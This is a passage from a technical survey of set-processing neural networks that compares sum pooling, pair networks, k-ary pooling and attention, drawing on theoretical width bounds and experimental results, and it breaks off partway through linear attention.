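Sum pooling struggles with this pair function because of its rank. As a power series, μ(z) is 1/4 − (15/16)z − (15/64)z² − …, with every power present. Multiplying D such series gives a term for every combination of exponents, and each term is a separate product of a function of x and the same function of y. Pooling these terms one by one would take an exponential number of sums. Zweig and Bruna use a rank argument to show that, with analytic activations, the decoder cannot get by with fewer sums by combining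 them in some way other than multiplying and adding.

The argument is easiest to follow for sets of n single numbers. Let p_t be the sum of the t-th powers of the elements, divided by √t. Every analytic encoder is a power series, so each pooled number is a constant plus a weighted sum of p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The decoder is also a power series, so the output is a weighted sum of products such as p₂, p₁p₃ or p₂p₂p₅. Zweig and Bruna chose a probability distribution over input sets that makes different products uncorrelated whenever at least one has total power n or less. They could then calculate the error separately for each product, and they looked only at products of two power sums, p_t × p_u, with t and u at most n/2.

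Only the part of the decoder that multiplies exactly two pooled numbers contributes to these products. Their coefficients form a square table with a row for each t and a column for each u. If the network has L pooled numbers, the table has rank at most L, where rank means the same as it does for a pair function. The target is the sum of p_t × p_t for t up to n/2, scaled so that its average square is 1. Its table has equal numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is n/2. A table of rank L leaves at least a fraction 1 − 2L/n of the target unexplained, so with n/4 pooled numbers the average squared error is at least one half.

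With D coordinates there is a power sum for every combination of exponents, so the table becomes exponentially large. For a simple target built in the same way, on sets of 40 elements with 11 coordinates, the table has 184,756 rows, and a sum-pooling network with half that many pooled numbers still has an average squared error of at least 1/12. This target can take very large values, however, which makes it hard for a pair network to approximate too, so Zweig and Bruna replaced it with the function built from μ, whose values stay moderate. The bound of 1/12 also holds for this function, however large the encoder and decoder are. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 on the same scale, so the bound allows a sum-pooling network to capture much of the function, but not to approximate it closely.

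The result depends on strong assumptions. The inputs are complex numbers on the unit circle. The activations must be complex analytic, which excludes ReLU and even taking the real part of a number. The input distribution is also unusual, since half of the elements are multiples of one random vector and the other half are multiples of another. Zweig and Bruna named the restriction to analytic functions as the main limitation and conjectured that the bounds would hold without it. They also left open whether gradient descent can learn the function efficiently, which affects whether the pair network has an advantage in practice.

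### Encoding a set with fewer numbers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, proved that the bounds do not hold without the restriction. Any continuous permutation-invariant function of n elements with D coordinates each can be represented by a continuous encoder and a continuous decoder with a pooled width of at most n⁴D². The same is true for functions of complex numbers, up to a constant factor in the width.

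Their encoder takes weighted sums of the coordinates and applies the exponential function to each (a second version uses powers). The main difficulty, as in the example of {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, is keeping track of which coordinate values belong to the same element. They solved it with an anchor, a weighted sum of the coordinates that takes a different value for each distinct element. For example, x₁ + 2x₂ is an anchor for {(0, 0), (1, 1)} because it takes the values 0 and 3. By pooling each coordinate together with the anchor, the encoder preserves which coordinate value goes with which anchor value, and hence which coordinates belong together. No single weighted sum is an anchor for every set, since two different elements can give the same value, but a collection of n(n − 1)(D − 1)/2 + 1 well-chosen sums always contains at least one anchor.

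The bound n⁴D² is still large in practice. For 20 elements with 20 coordinates each, it is 64 million, and Wang and colleagues did not examine how far one could lower it. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs via a Finite Witness Theorem*, showed that 2nD + 1 pooled numbers can identify any set of up to n elements, which is 801 in the same example. No continuous encoder can do this with fewer than nD numbers, or 400. Their encoder is one layer of neurons with an analytic activation that is not a polynomial, such as tanh. Almost every random choice of weights works, without training. If the elements lie in a closed and bounded region, every continuous permutation-invariant function of n elements also has a continuous decoder that computes it from the pooled numbers.

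| Result | Encoder | Decoder | Pooled width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zweig and Bruna | analytic, any size | analytic, any size | exponential width necessary for one function |
| Wang and colleagues | exponentials of weighted sums | continuous, any size | n⁴D² sufficient for every continuous function |
| Amir and colleagues | one layer, analytic activation | continuous, any size | 2nD + 1 sufficient for every continuous function |

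These results do not contradict each other. For complex inputs, the encoder of Wang and colleagues first separates the real and imaginary parts, which the networks of Zweig and Bruna cannot do, and the decoder only has to be continuous. Wang and colleagues wrote that a polynomial width is sufficient if the decoder uses activations that are not analytic. Their theorem and that of Amir and colleagues show that a small pooled vector can identify the set and that some continuous decoder exists, but they do not limit the decoder's size. Wang and colleagues did not explore the decoder's complexity, which they noted "may be high in practice". None of the three papers establishes whether an ordinary ReLU network with sum pooling and a modest total size can compute every function that a small pair network can.

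### The work left to the decoder

The distance between two numbers shows how the decoder's task can be hard even when the pooled vector is short. With the sum s₁ and the sum of squares s₂ as pooled numbers,

|x − y| = √(2s₂ − s₁²)

For x = 5.01 and y = 4.99, s₁ is 10 and s₂ is 50.0002, which gives the correct distance of 0.02. Rounding s₂ to 50, an error of four parts in a million, changes the distance to 0. The squared distance, 2s₂ − s₁², is less sensitive to this error because it avoids the square root, whose slope grows without limit near zero.

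Amir and colleagues proved that some version of this problem affects every sum-pooling network whose encoder is differentiable at even a single point. Near such a point the encoder is almost a straight line, so moving two elements at that point a small distance ε in opposite directions changes their encodings by nearly opposite amounts. For the encoder x², the pooled sum changes by only 2ε², or 0.0002 when ε is 0.01. The decoder has to magnify this change more as ε shrinks, and no fixed limit on the magnification is enough for all sets.

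Sum pooling with a ReLU encoder can give different sets identical pooled vectors. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. If x − ε, x and x + ε lie in the same region, the sets {x, x} and {x − ε, x + ε} have the same pooled vector, however wide that vector is. A larger encoder can make the regions smaller, so it can still approximate any continuous function, but no ReLU encoder of fixed size distinguishes all sets.

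In numerical tests on random sets of 1,000 points in space, Amir and colleagues found that narrow encoders with ReLU-like activations gave some different sets the same pooled vector, while those with analytic activations never did. The kind of activation made little difference at large pooled widths. In a test on 600 graphs, networks with analytic activations that summed over each node's neighbours told apart all the nodes they should have been able to, even with one number per node. But some of those numbers differed by only about 10⁻⁷, compared with a typical difference of 0.1. Amir and colleagues did not claim that analytic activations work better in practice.

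### Learned pooling

Recent work has also changed the pooling step itself. Tokar and Sanner (2026), in *Improving Set Function Approximation with Quasi-Arithmetic Neural Networks*, replaced the sum by a mean that the network learns:

pooled vector = ψ⁻¹(average of ψ(encoder(x_i)) over all elements)

Tokar and Sanner's QUANNs apply an invertible neural network ψ to each value, average the results, and apply ψ⁻¹ to the average. If ψ is the logarithm, this gives the geometric mean, which is 2.88 for {1, 4, 6}. If ψ is the square, the result is 4.20, and if ψ is a steep exponential, it is almost the maximum. Their QUANN-1 encodes single elements.

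This pooling step does not operate on pairs. If we treat ψ as the last part of the encoder and ψ⁻¹ as the first part of the decoder, the network just averages its encodings. Tokar and Sanner acknowledge this equivalence but argue that linking the encoder and decoder through ψ improves training and adds flexibility when the encoder is fixed. They compared QUANN-1 with versions without ψ on ten functions of random point clouds, and QUANN-1 had the lowest error on nine. For the variance, its average squared error was 74, compared with 132 when they removed ψ and 105 when they also enlarged the encoder and decoder to make up for the lost parameters. When they kept ψ but summed instead of averaging, the error rose to 589. This is probably because the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so a decoder that receives averages does not have to divide by the number of elements.

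Another option is to give each element a weight. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, do this in a network that controls a team of players in computer games. A small network computes a score for each element from that element alone, and a softmax turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The weight of an element therefore depends on all the others, which looks like a comparison between elements. But the pooled vector is

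(sum of e^score(x_i) × x_i) ÷ (sum of e^score(x_i))

which is a ratio of two sums over single elements, like the centre of mass. If the exponentials for {1, 4, 6} are 2, 16 and 64, the sums are 450 and 82 and the result is 5.49. An ordinary sum-pooling network can compute this with a decoder that divides. In the full model of Zhao and colleagues, the comparisons between players take place earlier, in attention layers.

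### Whether these networks capture relationships

Tokar and Sanner write that networks which encode single elements obviously "fail to capture the relationships between elements of the set". This is false as a claim about what such networks can compute. The sum of squared differences depends only on relationships between elements, and a sum-pooling network computes it exactly with three pooled numbers. The claim is true of networks whose decoder is only a weighted sum. For other networks, Wagstaff and colleagues more accurately write that relational reasoning is not built into the model but "can still be learned". They add that the developers of k-ary pooling suspected that leaving the decoder to learn relationships makes training harder on tasks that depend heavily on them.

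Tokar and Sanner tested this experimentally. In one task, the input is a set of images of handwritten digits and the target is the variance of the digits, which is a pair function by the identity above. In another, the networks predict two energy levels of a molecule, HOMO and LUMO, from its atoms and their positions. The table gives the average squared errors. The Set Transformer and QUANN-2 use attention, so they have a pair operation.

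| Network | Pair operation | Variance of digits | Variance, pre-trained encoder | HOMO | LUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | no | 1.75 | 4.25 | 179 | 399 |
| QUANN-1 | no | 0.61 | 0.63 | 160 | 375 |
| Set Transformer | yes | 2.28 | 2.32 | 166 | 462 |
| QUANN-2 | yes | 0.61 | 0.62 | 105 | 258 |

QUANN-1 did as well as QUANN-2 on the variance, and Deep Sets had a somewhat lower error than the Set Transformer. The pair operation brought no visible benefit, while the learned pooling reduced the error to about a third of Deep Sets' error.

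Plain sum pooling did worse with a pre-trained encoder. Tokar and Sanner trained the encoder to recognise digits and then froze it, so it could no longer learn to output squares or other values suited to computing the variance. The error of Deep Sets more than doubled, while that of the Set Transformer hardly changed. This fits the idea that sum pooling depends on an encoder that outputs the values the decoder needs, although QUANN-1 coped with the frozen encoder without a pair operation.

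On molecules, QUANN-2 had about a third less error than QUANN-1 in predicting both energy levels, HOMO and LUMO, which suggests that the attention step helped. But the Set Transformer was only slightly better than Deep Sets on HOMO and worse on LUMO. The forces between atoms depend on their distances, and functions such as 1 ÷ distance, unlike squared distances, do not reduce to a few pooled sums. A network that receives both atoms at once can compute such functions directly for each pair.

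## Applying a network to every pair

The most direct way to give a network a pair operation is to run one small network on every pair of elements and add up the results. In 2017, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, proposed this design under the name Relation Network:

output = decoder(sum of g(o_i, o_j) over all i and j)

The elements o₁, …, o_n are vectors, and g and the decoder are fully connected networks. The encoder is g, which takes two elements as input instead of one. It can treat its two inputs differently, and the sum is still permutation-invariant because it includes each pair in both orders.

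### A set of four elements

Wagstaff and colleagues use the set {w, x, y, z} as their example. It has 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of distinct elements, since (w, x) and (x, w) count separately. The Relation Network formula also pairs each element with itself, which makes 16 pairs. Suppose the set is {1, 4, 6, 10} and g is a single neuron, g(x, y) = ReLU(x − y). The table gives its output for every pair.

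| | y = 1 | y = 4 | y = 6 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

For each pair of numbers, one order gives the distance between them and the other gives 0, so the pooled sum, 29, is the total of the six distances. A decoder that divides by 6 returns the average distance, 4.83. The pair network needs one neuron and one pooled number to compute this total, whereas no fixed number of products of pooled sums gives it exactly for every set, because the function |x − y| has no finite rank.

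If the decoder only takes a weighted sum of the pooled numbers and adds a constant, the output contains contributions from single elements, which come from g(x, x), and pairwise interactions, which come from g(x, y) + g(y, x). It contains no interactions of order three or higher. Such a network could represent the clash between garlic and vanilla, but not how lobster weakens it. As with sum pooling, the decoder has to produce any interaction of higher order than the encoder's.

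### Sharing one network across pairs, and the cost

A fully connected network that receives the four numbers as one list could do the same calculation with twelve neurons, one for each ordered pair, but training would have to find each neuron's weights separately. Santoro and colleagues argue that, for n objects, an ordinary network has to learn n² copies of the same function, whereas a Relation Network learns one function, g, and applies it n² times. Because g is trained on many pairs from each example, it is less likely to overfit to the features of any one pair. However, each example has a label only for the whole set, so training must still determine which pairs were responsible for the output.

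Applying the same network to every pair assumes that one rule holds for all of them. This is reasonable for planets or atoms, whose vectors include their properties, but not for the columns of a table, where age may interact differently with income than with height. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) therefore applies one shared network to every pair of input features but also gives it a learned vector specific to each pair.

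Processing all pairs requires running the encoder once for each pair. The table shows how the number of runs grows for ordered groups of distinct elements.

| Elements in the set | Single elements | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 997,002,000 |

A symmetric encoder, for which g(x, y) = g(y, x), has to process only half of the pairs, but the computation still grows with the square of the set size. Wagstaff and colleagues note that sum pooling suits point clouds, which may contain thousands of points, because its computation grows linearly with the set size.

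### k-ary pooling

Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, describe sum-pooling and pair networks as two cases of one scheme. It starts from any function of an ordered list, applies it to every ordering of the set and averages the results. The average is permutation-invariant, but a set of ten elements has 3,628,800 orderings. If the function uses only the first k elements of each list, many orderings give the same result, and it is enough to average over the n!/(n − k)! ordered groups of k distinct elements. This is k-ary pooling. Sum pooling is the case k = 1, up to a division by the number of elements, and pair networks are the case k = 2. (The name comes from Janossy densities, which describe random patterns of points.)

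Murphy and colleagues proved that k-ary pooling can express every function that (k − 1)-ary pooling can express, and some others besides. The inclusion is easy, because an encoder for k elements can ignore the last one. To show that the larger class contains something new, they used the product of k numbers. A mixed difference confirms this for k = 2. On sets of two numbers, pooling with k = 1 gives functions of the form F(x, y) = a(x) + a(y), and for all of these

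F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0) = 2a(1) − 2[a(1) + a(0)] + 2a(0) = 0

For the product x × y, the same expression is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so no choice of a can produce the product.

The theorem applies only to the pooled result, without a decoder. A decoder removes the difference in this example, at least for positive numbers, because x × y = e^(log x + log y). The encoder takes the logarithm of each number, and the decoder exponentiates the sum. Murphy and colleagues similarly conclude that if Deep Sets can represent functions that depend on groups of elements, the decoder must be modeling that dependence. Their example is the range of a set, the largest distance between any two of its numbers. An encoder that receives one number at a time cannot compute any distance, so the decoder has to separate the numbers mixed together in the sum.

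With a decoder, any k is enough to approximate all continuous permutation-invariant functions, as long as the pooled vector is wide enough. A larger k might reduce the necessary width. When k equals the size of the set, one pooled number is enough, since the encoder can compute the target function itself. For k between 1 and the set size, Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026), in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*, proved the first lower bound that grows with the set. For n elements with D coordinates each, the width must be at least on the order of the k-th root of D(n − k). For 20 elements with 20 coordinates, their formulas give lower bounds of 380 pooled numbers for sum pooling and 10 for a pair network. The smallest width known to be enough is 801 for both, so a pair network might need far fewer pooled numbers than sum pooling or just as many.

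Their proof uses the fact that a k-ary pooled vector contains no interactions of order higher than k. For k = 2, the mixed difference of two elements in the pooled vector therefore does not depend on the other 18. Suppose each of the two elements can take 19 values, one of which is a reference value. At least one element has the reference value in 37 of the 361 combinations. If two versions of the other 18 elements give the same pooled vector in those 37 combinations, they give the same pooled vector in all 361. With nine pooled numbers, agreement in the 37 combinations amounts to 333 equations, while the 18 elements have 360 coordinates to vary. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, there are then two clearly different versions that satisfy all the equations, so no decoder can tell them apart.

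Sum pooling with ReLU encoders can give different sets identical pooled vectors, and encoding pairs instead of single elements does not remove this weakness either. *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling* (2025) extends this result to k-ary pooling, showing that with such encoders some different sets share a pooled vector unless k equals the full size of the set.

### Arithmetic on small sets

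Murphy and colleagues tested k = 1, 2 and 3 on five tasks with integers. The sum and range tasks used sets of five integers between 0 and 99, and the variance task used ten integers from the same interval. The other two tasks, counting the distinct values and summing them, used ten integers between 0 and 9. Each task had 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and they trained each network 15 times from different random starting weights. The encoder had one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 30 neurons. The decoder was either a weighted sum plus a constant or a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

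The table gives the share of test sets answered exactly right, averaged over the runs. For the variance, it gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Decoder | k | Sum | Range | Sum of distinct values | Number of distinct values | Variance (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weighted sum | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 119.05 |
| weighted sum | 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 4.37 |
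| weighted sum | 3 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 8.99 |
| hidden layer | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| hidden layer | 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.49 |
| hidden layer | 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.90 |

With a weighted sum as the decoder, the network for k = 1 is additive, and its error of 119 on the variance is close to the lowest an additive function can achieve. In the functional ANOVA for ten independent integers, pairwise interactions account for about 22 per cent of the variation in the target, so any additive function has an error of at least 112. The pair network can represent the variance exactly, because the variance can be written as a sum of squared differences over pairs, and its error was 4.37.

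Counting the distinct values in a set shows why groups of three can help when the decoder is simple. Each value should count once, however often it occurs. With pairs, one can start from the number of elements and subtract 1 for every pair of equal elements, so a value that occurs m times contributes m − m(m − 1)/2. This is 1 for m = 1 and m = 2, but 0 for m = 3. Adding 1 for every group of three equal elements corrects the count for m = 3, but a value that occurs four times then counts as 2. Higher values of k make such a count correct for more sets.

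With a hidden layer in the decoder, sum pooling went from 4 to 97 per cent on the range, the same as the pair network, and had the lowest error of the three on the variance. Murphy and colleagues found that the networks with k = 2 and 3 also did worse on their training data. They attributed the gap to difficulties in training, since these networks can represent more functions. With this decoder, the networks with larger k needed about 2,000 passes through the training data to reach their best results, while those with k = 1 reached good weights much sooner.

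Part of the gap arose because Murphy and colleagues kept the number of weights about equal by describing each integer with a vector of 100 numbers for k = 1, 50 for k = 2 and 33 for k = 3. When all three networks used vectors of 100, the pair network with the simple decoder had an error of 0.71 on the variance, compared with 1.95 for sum pooling with a hidden layer. The two networks had about the same number of weights (6,061 and 6,231). So a pair operation helped on a task that is itself a sum over pairs. When the decoder also had a hidden layer, the pair operation did not help, and the wider pair network's error was 2.65.

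On the range task, the wider pair network still got only 9 per cent right with the simple decoder, but 99 per cent with the decoder that had a hidden layer. The range is the largest distance between any two elements, which is not a sum over pairs, so here the pair operation could not replace the decoder.

Murphy and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the whole set, in a new random order at each training step. The best network got nearly every range right and had an error of 0.40 on the variance when they averaged its outputs over 20 random orders. The recurrent networks had 30,000 to 52,000 weights, several times as many as the others, so larger groups may not be the only reason for their lower error.

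The arithmetic experiments show that a pair operation leaves the decoder less to compute, and that on small inputs a good decoder can do this computation instead. The sets had at most ten elements, each a single integer, whereas Zweig and Bruna's proof that sum pooling needs exponential width concerns elements with many coordinates. The networks with k = 2 and 3 also had an advantage because Murphy and colleagues sorted the integers for them beforehand to reduce the number of groups, so the encoder always received the smaller number first.

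They found a similar result on a graph of interacting proteins, where the task was to predict a protein's functions from the proteins it interacts with. A recurrent network scored 0.54 (1 is perfect) when it read three randomly chosen neighbours at each step and 0.70 when it read 25. The plain average over all neighbours, which has no pair operation, scored 0.77, about the same as a recurrent network that read almost all of them.

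### Questions about images

Santoro and colleagues tested the Relation Network mainly on questions about images. One test used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders, with questions such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. A convolutional network first turns each image into a grid of vectors, each describing one region. Four layers that each halve the width and height reduce a 128 × 128 pixel image to an 8 × 8 grid. The model appends each cell's coordinates to its vector and treats the 64 cells as a set, which gives 4,096 pairs, including each cell paired with itself. A recurrent network turns the question into a vector q, and the encoder receives q with every pair, as g(o_i, o_j, q), because the question determines which relations matter.

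The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for three question types. "Compare attribute" questions ask, for instance, whether two objects have the same material, and "query attribute" questions ask for a property of one object. The strongest earlier model trained only on images and questions used stacked attention, which weights image regions by their relevance to the question but does not compare them with each other.

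| Model | All questions | Count | Compare attribute | Query attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the type of question | 41.8 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 36.0 |
| Stacked attention, as published | 68.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 85.3 |
| Stacked attention, retrained by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 82.6 |
| Relation Network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.0 | 95.0 |

On questions that compare two objects, the earlier published model did little better than guessing, while the Relation Network made few errors. The pair operation does not account for all of this difference, since retraining the earlier model with better settings raised its score on these questions by 23 points. The Relation Network also gained on questions about a single object, probably because many of them identify the object by its relation to others, as in "the small object in front of the yellow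 thing". Santoro and colleagues note that CLEVR does not sort its questions by how relational they are.

They therefore built a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR. Each of its 10,000 images contains six shapes, each a square or a circle in a different colour. Half of the questions concern one object, such as the shape of the red one. The other half are relational, such as the shape of the object furthest from the grey one, or how many objects have the same shape as the green one. A convolutional network followed by a Relation Network got more than 94 per cent right on both halves. With an ordinary fully connected network in place of the Relation Network, accuracy was similar on the non-relational questions but only 63 per cent on the relational ones. On questions about the closest or furthest object, it was 52.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

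Santoro and colleagues concluded that models without a relational component struggle with such tasks or may be "completely incapable" of solving them. The experiment supports the first half of this claim better than the second, because a fully connected network of sufficient size can represent the answer but failed to learn it from about 10,000 images. The Relation Network also differs from the fully connected network in two ways, since it has a built-in pair operation and uses the same weights for all pairs. Santoro and colleagues did not include a sum-pooling network, which shares weights but has no pair operation and would have separated the two effects.

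The question about the furthest object is hard even with a pair operation, because the encoder can compute one object's distance from the grey one, but finding the largest of five distances requires information from all the pairs. One solution uses the same exponential trick as the maximum of a set. For each object at distance d from the grey one, the encoder returns e^(ad), and it puts the result in one pooled number for circles and in another for squares. If a is large, the furthest object's value dominates the pooled numbers, and the decoder only needs to check which of the two is larger. Training is not guaranteed to find this solution.

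In another experiment, ten balls moved on a table, and invisible springs or rods connected some of them. Given the balls' positions over 16 time steps, a Relation Network identified all the connections in 93 per cent of test scenes and counted the groups of connected balls correctly in 95 per cent. A fully connected network with a similar number of weights did no better than chance on either task. The benefit was less clear on bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about short texts. With sentences as elements, the Relation Network passed 18 types, while two earlier models with an external memory had passed 18 and 19.

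### Tracking several objects

In *End-to-End Recurrent Multi-Object Tracking and Trajectory Prediction with Relational Reasoning*, Fuchs, Kosiorek and colleagues (2019) compared ways of exchanging information between moving objects, and sum pooling was not the best in their tests. They ran one copy of a tracking network for each object and added a step in which the copies could share information. They measured the overlap between an object's predicted and true bounding boxes, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

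In a first simulation, four balls in a box repelled each other, and the network had to predict their positions three steps ahead. Trackers that exchanged no information reached an overlap of 95 per cent, because each ball's past motion revealed enough about the forces on it to predict where it would go. A model of interacting objects therefore does not always need a pair operation.

To make the exchange necessary, Fuchs and colleagues gave each ball a random colour at every time step. Balls of the same colour repelled each other and balls of different colours attracted each other, so past motion no longer revealed the next force. Without exchange, the overlap fell to 47 per cent, not far above the 34 per cent achieved by predicting that no ball moves. Attention between the objects reached 76 per cent. Taking the maximum across the objects' vectors improved on trackers without exchange by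 about 17 points, but remained well below attention. Averaging the vectors, a form of Deep Sets, also did worse than attention. A fully connected network over the list of all objects did slightly worse than no exchange, which Fuchs and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the arbitrary order of the list.

The gains on real video were much smaller. Attention raised the overlap from 66.6 to 68.5 per cent on MOTChallenge, a collection of street scenes, and from 56.1 to 57.3 per cent on videos filmed by a drone. On the traffic videos of UA-DETRAC, it lowered the overlap from 68.4 to 68.1 per cent, although it helped by 0.9 points in crowded scenes. Fuchs and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, because a model that exchanges information between objects has whole scenes as its training examples, and there are fewer scenes than objects, which would otherwise each be an independent example.

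### Pairs of what?

A pair network compares whatever vectors it receives. In the image experiments, each vector represented one cell of a grid, which may contain part of an object, two objects or only background. If an object covers several cells, its relation to another object is spread over many pairs. Huang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Better Set Representations For Relational Reasoning*, studied this problem and found that an ordinary network cannot in general turn an image into a clean list of its objects.

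Their argument is about continuity. Suppose an image shows two identical green circles, one on the left and one on the right, and a network outputs a list with one entry, or slot, for each circle. Slot 1 describes the left circle. If the pair rotates half a turn about its midpoint and the list changes gradually, slot 1 follows its circle to the right. But the final image is the same as the first, so the network must output the original list, with slot 1 describing the circle on the left. The list must therefore jump at some point during the rotation, which feedforward networks with the usual activations cannot do because they are continuous. Huang and colleagues show that such networks instead divide the image by location. As a circle moves, its description shifts gradually from one slot to another, and partway through, two slots each describe part of it. An earlier paper had named this the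 responsibility problem, since the question is which slot is responsible for which object.

Their solution, the Set Refiner Network, changes the list after the convolutional network has produced it. It works as follows:

1. The convolutional network produces a first guess at the set of objects and, separately, a vector z that summarises the image.
2. A permutation-invariant encoder turns the guessed set into a vector of the same length as z.
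3. Gradient descent changes the elements of the set, not the weights, to bring the encoder's output closer to z. In the experiments on questions about images this took five steps.
4. The refined set goes to the Relation Network or another module.

Small changes in the image can lead this search to quite different sets, which is how it can approximate the jumps. Huang and colleagues tested the model by having it reconstruct images of up to ten coloured circles from its slots. They counted a success when the number of non-empty slots equalled the number of circles. Refinement raised the success rate from 45 to 96 per cent for one circle and from 2 to 65 per cent for five.

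On Sort-of-CLEVR, with 100,000 training images, refinement raised a Relation Network's accuracy on the relational questions from 95.1 to 96.9 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions about the furthest object, where accuracy rose from 91.4 to 95.9 per cent. Removing the refinement steps from the trained model lowered accuracy on the relational questions to 63 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether rotating the objects' positions changed the models' answers, which it should not. They selected images in which the furthest object was at least twice as far away as the next, and on which both models were more than 99 per cent accurate. They then rotated each image's object positions through 720 angles and counted the image as passed only if the answer was right at every angle. The plain Relation Network passed 61 per cent of the images and the refined one 93 per cent. On copies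 of a single easy arrangement placed at 200 positions, the plain network passed 1.5 per cent and the refined network 96.7 per cent. The criterion is strict, since a model that was wrong at one angle in 200, independently each time, would pass only about 3 per cent of the images. Even so, the plain network made errors on questions with a clear answer, so despite its high test accuracy it had not learned a rule for distance that holds in all directions.

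### Pair modules since 2025

Networks that explicitly process pairs are still used, mostly as parts of larger models. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) first extracts objects from an image and converts each into a string of bits. One shared layer then compares the corresponding bits of the two objects in every unordered pair, so K objects give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Later layers receive only the results of these comparisons, so they must work with relations instead of the features of single objects.

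A network that processes unordered pairs needs a description of each pair that does not depend on order. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses the sum of the two vectors and the absolute value of their difference. For the numbers 1 and 4 these are 5 and 3, which determine the pair. But different pairs of vectors can share the same sum and absolute difference. For example, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)} both have the sum (1, 1) and the absolute difference (1, 1). Pooling the powers of each coordinate separately also fails to tell these pairs apart. The model has a second path that carries evidence the pair description may not fully retain.

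Other recent work reduces computation by discarding pairs. *RelateAnything* (2026) predicts relations between the objects in an image, such as one lying on another. For N objects there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, or 2,450 for 50 objects. The model keeps 400 pairs whose geometry makes a relation plausible, then narrows these to the 128 with the highest learned relatedness score. Only these go through the computationally intensive part of the network, a small transformer. The score is trained on pairs that people chose to label, so the model partly learns which relations annotators tend to mention and may discard a pair whose relation is real but rarely labelled.

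Most pairs in real scenes may have no relation worth modelling, and including them can reduce accuracy as well as speed. *Revisiting Weakly-Supervised Video Scene Graph Generation via Pair Affinity Learning* (2026) adds a module that estimates whether two objects in a video interact and reduces the influence of pairs that probably do not. In the quarter of test videos with the highest proportion of non-interacting pairs (93 to 99 per cent), the module raised the share of correct relations found among the model's top ten predictions by 4.28 points. In the quarter with the lowest proportion, the gain was 0.38 points.

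## Attention as an operation on pairs

The encoder of a pair network can compute any function of two elements. Attention computes only a single number for each pair, the score, and uses it to set a weight in a sum over individual elements.

### One attention step

An attention step takes a set of vectors x₁, …, x_n and returns a new vector for each. Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *From Mice to Trains*, set out the standard version, which dates from the first Transformer in 2017:

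1. Three matrices of learned weights turn each element x_i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i.
2. Each pair gets a score, s_ij = (q_i · k_j) ÷ √d. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and d, the embedding dimension, is the number of entries in a query or key.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights, a_ij = e^(s_ij) ÷ (e^(s_i1) + … + e^(s_in)). The weights for each i are positive and add up to 1.
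4. The new vector for element i is a_i1 v_1 + … + a_in v_n.

Attention combines two elements only in the second step. The query depends only on x_i and the key only on x_j, so the score is a sum of d products, and its rank as a function of the pair is at most d. A layer usually runs several such steps in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights.

For the set {1, 4, 6}, let the score of x and y be xy ÷ 10 and each element's value be the element itself. The attention step then gives these weights and outputs.

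| Element | Weight on 1 | Weight on 4 | Weight on 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 5.01 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 5.37 |

Attention is permutation-equivariant, so a network with one answer for the whole set still needs a pooling step afterwards.

The score of 1 and 4 is 0.4 whatever else the set contains, but the weight also depends on the other elements. Adding 10 to the set lowers the weight that element 1 gives to element 4 from 0.34 to 0.21, because the new element enlarges the denominator. The output for element 1 therefore contains interactions among three or more elements, although every score involves only two.

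For a single query q, the output of a head is

(sum of e^(q · k_j ÷ √d) × v_j) ÷ (sum of e^(q · k_j ÷ √d))

which is a ratio of two sums over single elements, like the weighted pooling of Zhao and colleagues. If q is a fixed learned vector that doesn't come from an element, the head is therefore a form of sum pooling. In the table above, each row is such a ratio. The pair operation consists in letting each element determine its own two sums.

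### Linear attention and its regrouping

Linear attention omits the exponential and the denominator, so the score itself is the weight. Let X be the table with one row for each element. The outputs for the whole set are then

X C Xᵀ X W

where C combines the query and key weights, W holds the value weights, and Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped. The product X C Xᵀ is the table of scores, with a row and a column for every element. Matrix multiplication gives the same result however one places the brackets, so

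(X C Xᵀ) X W = X C (Xᵀ X) W

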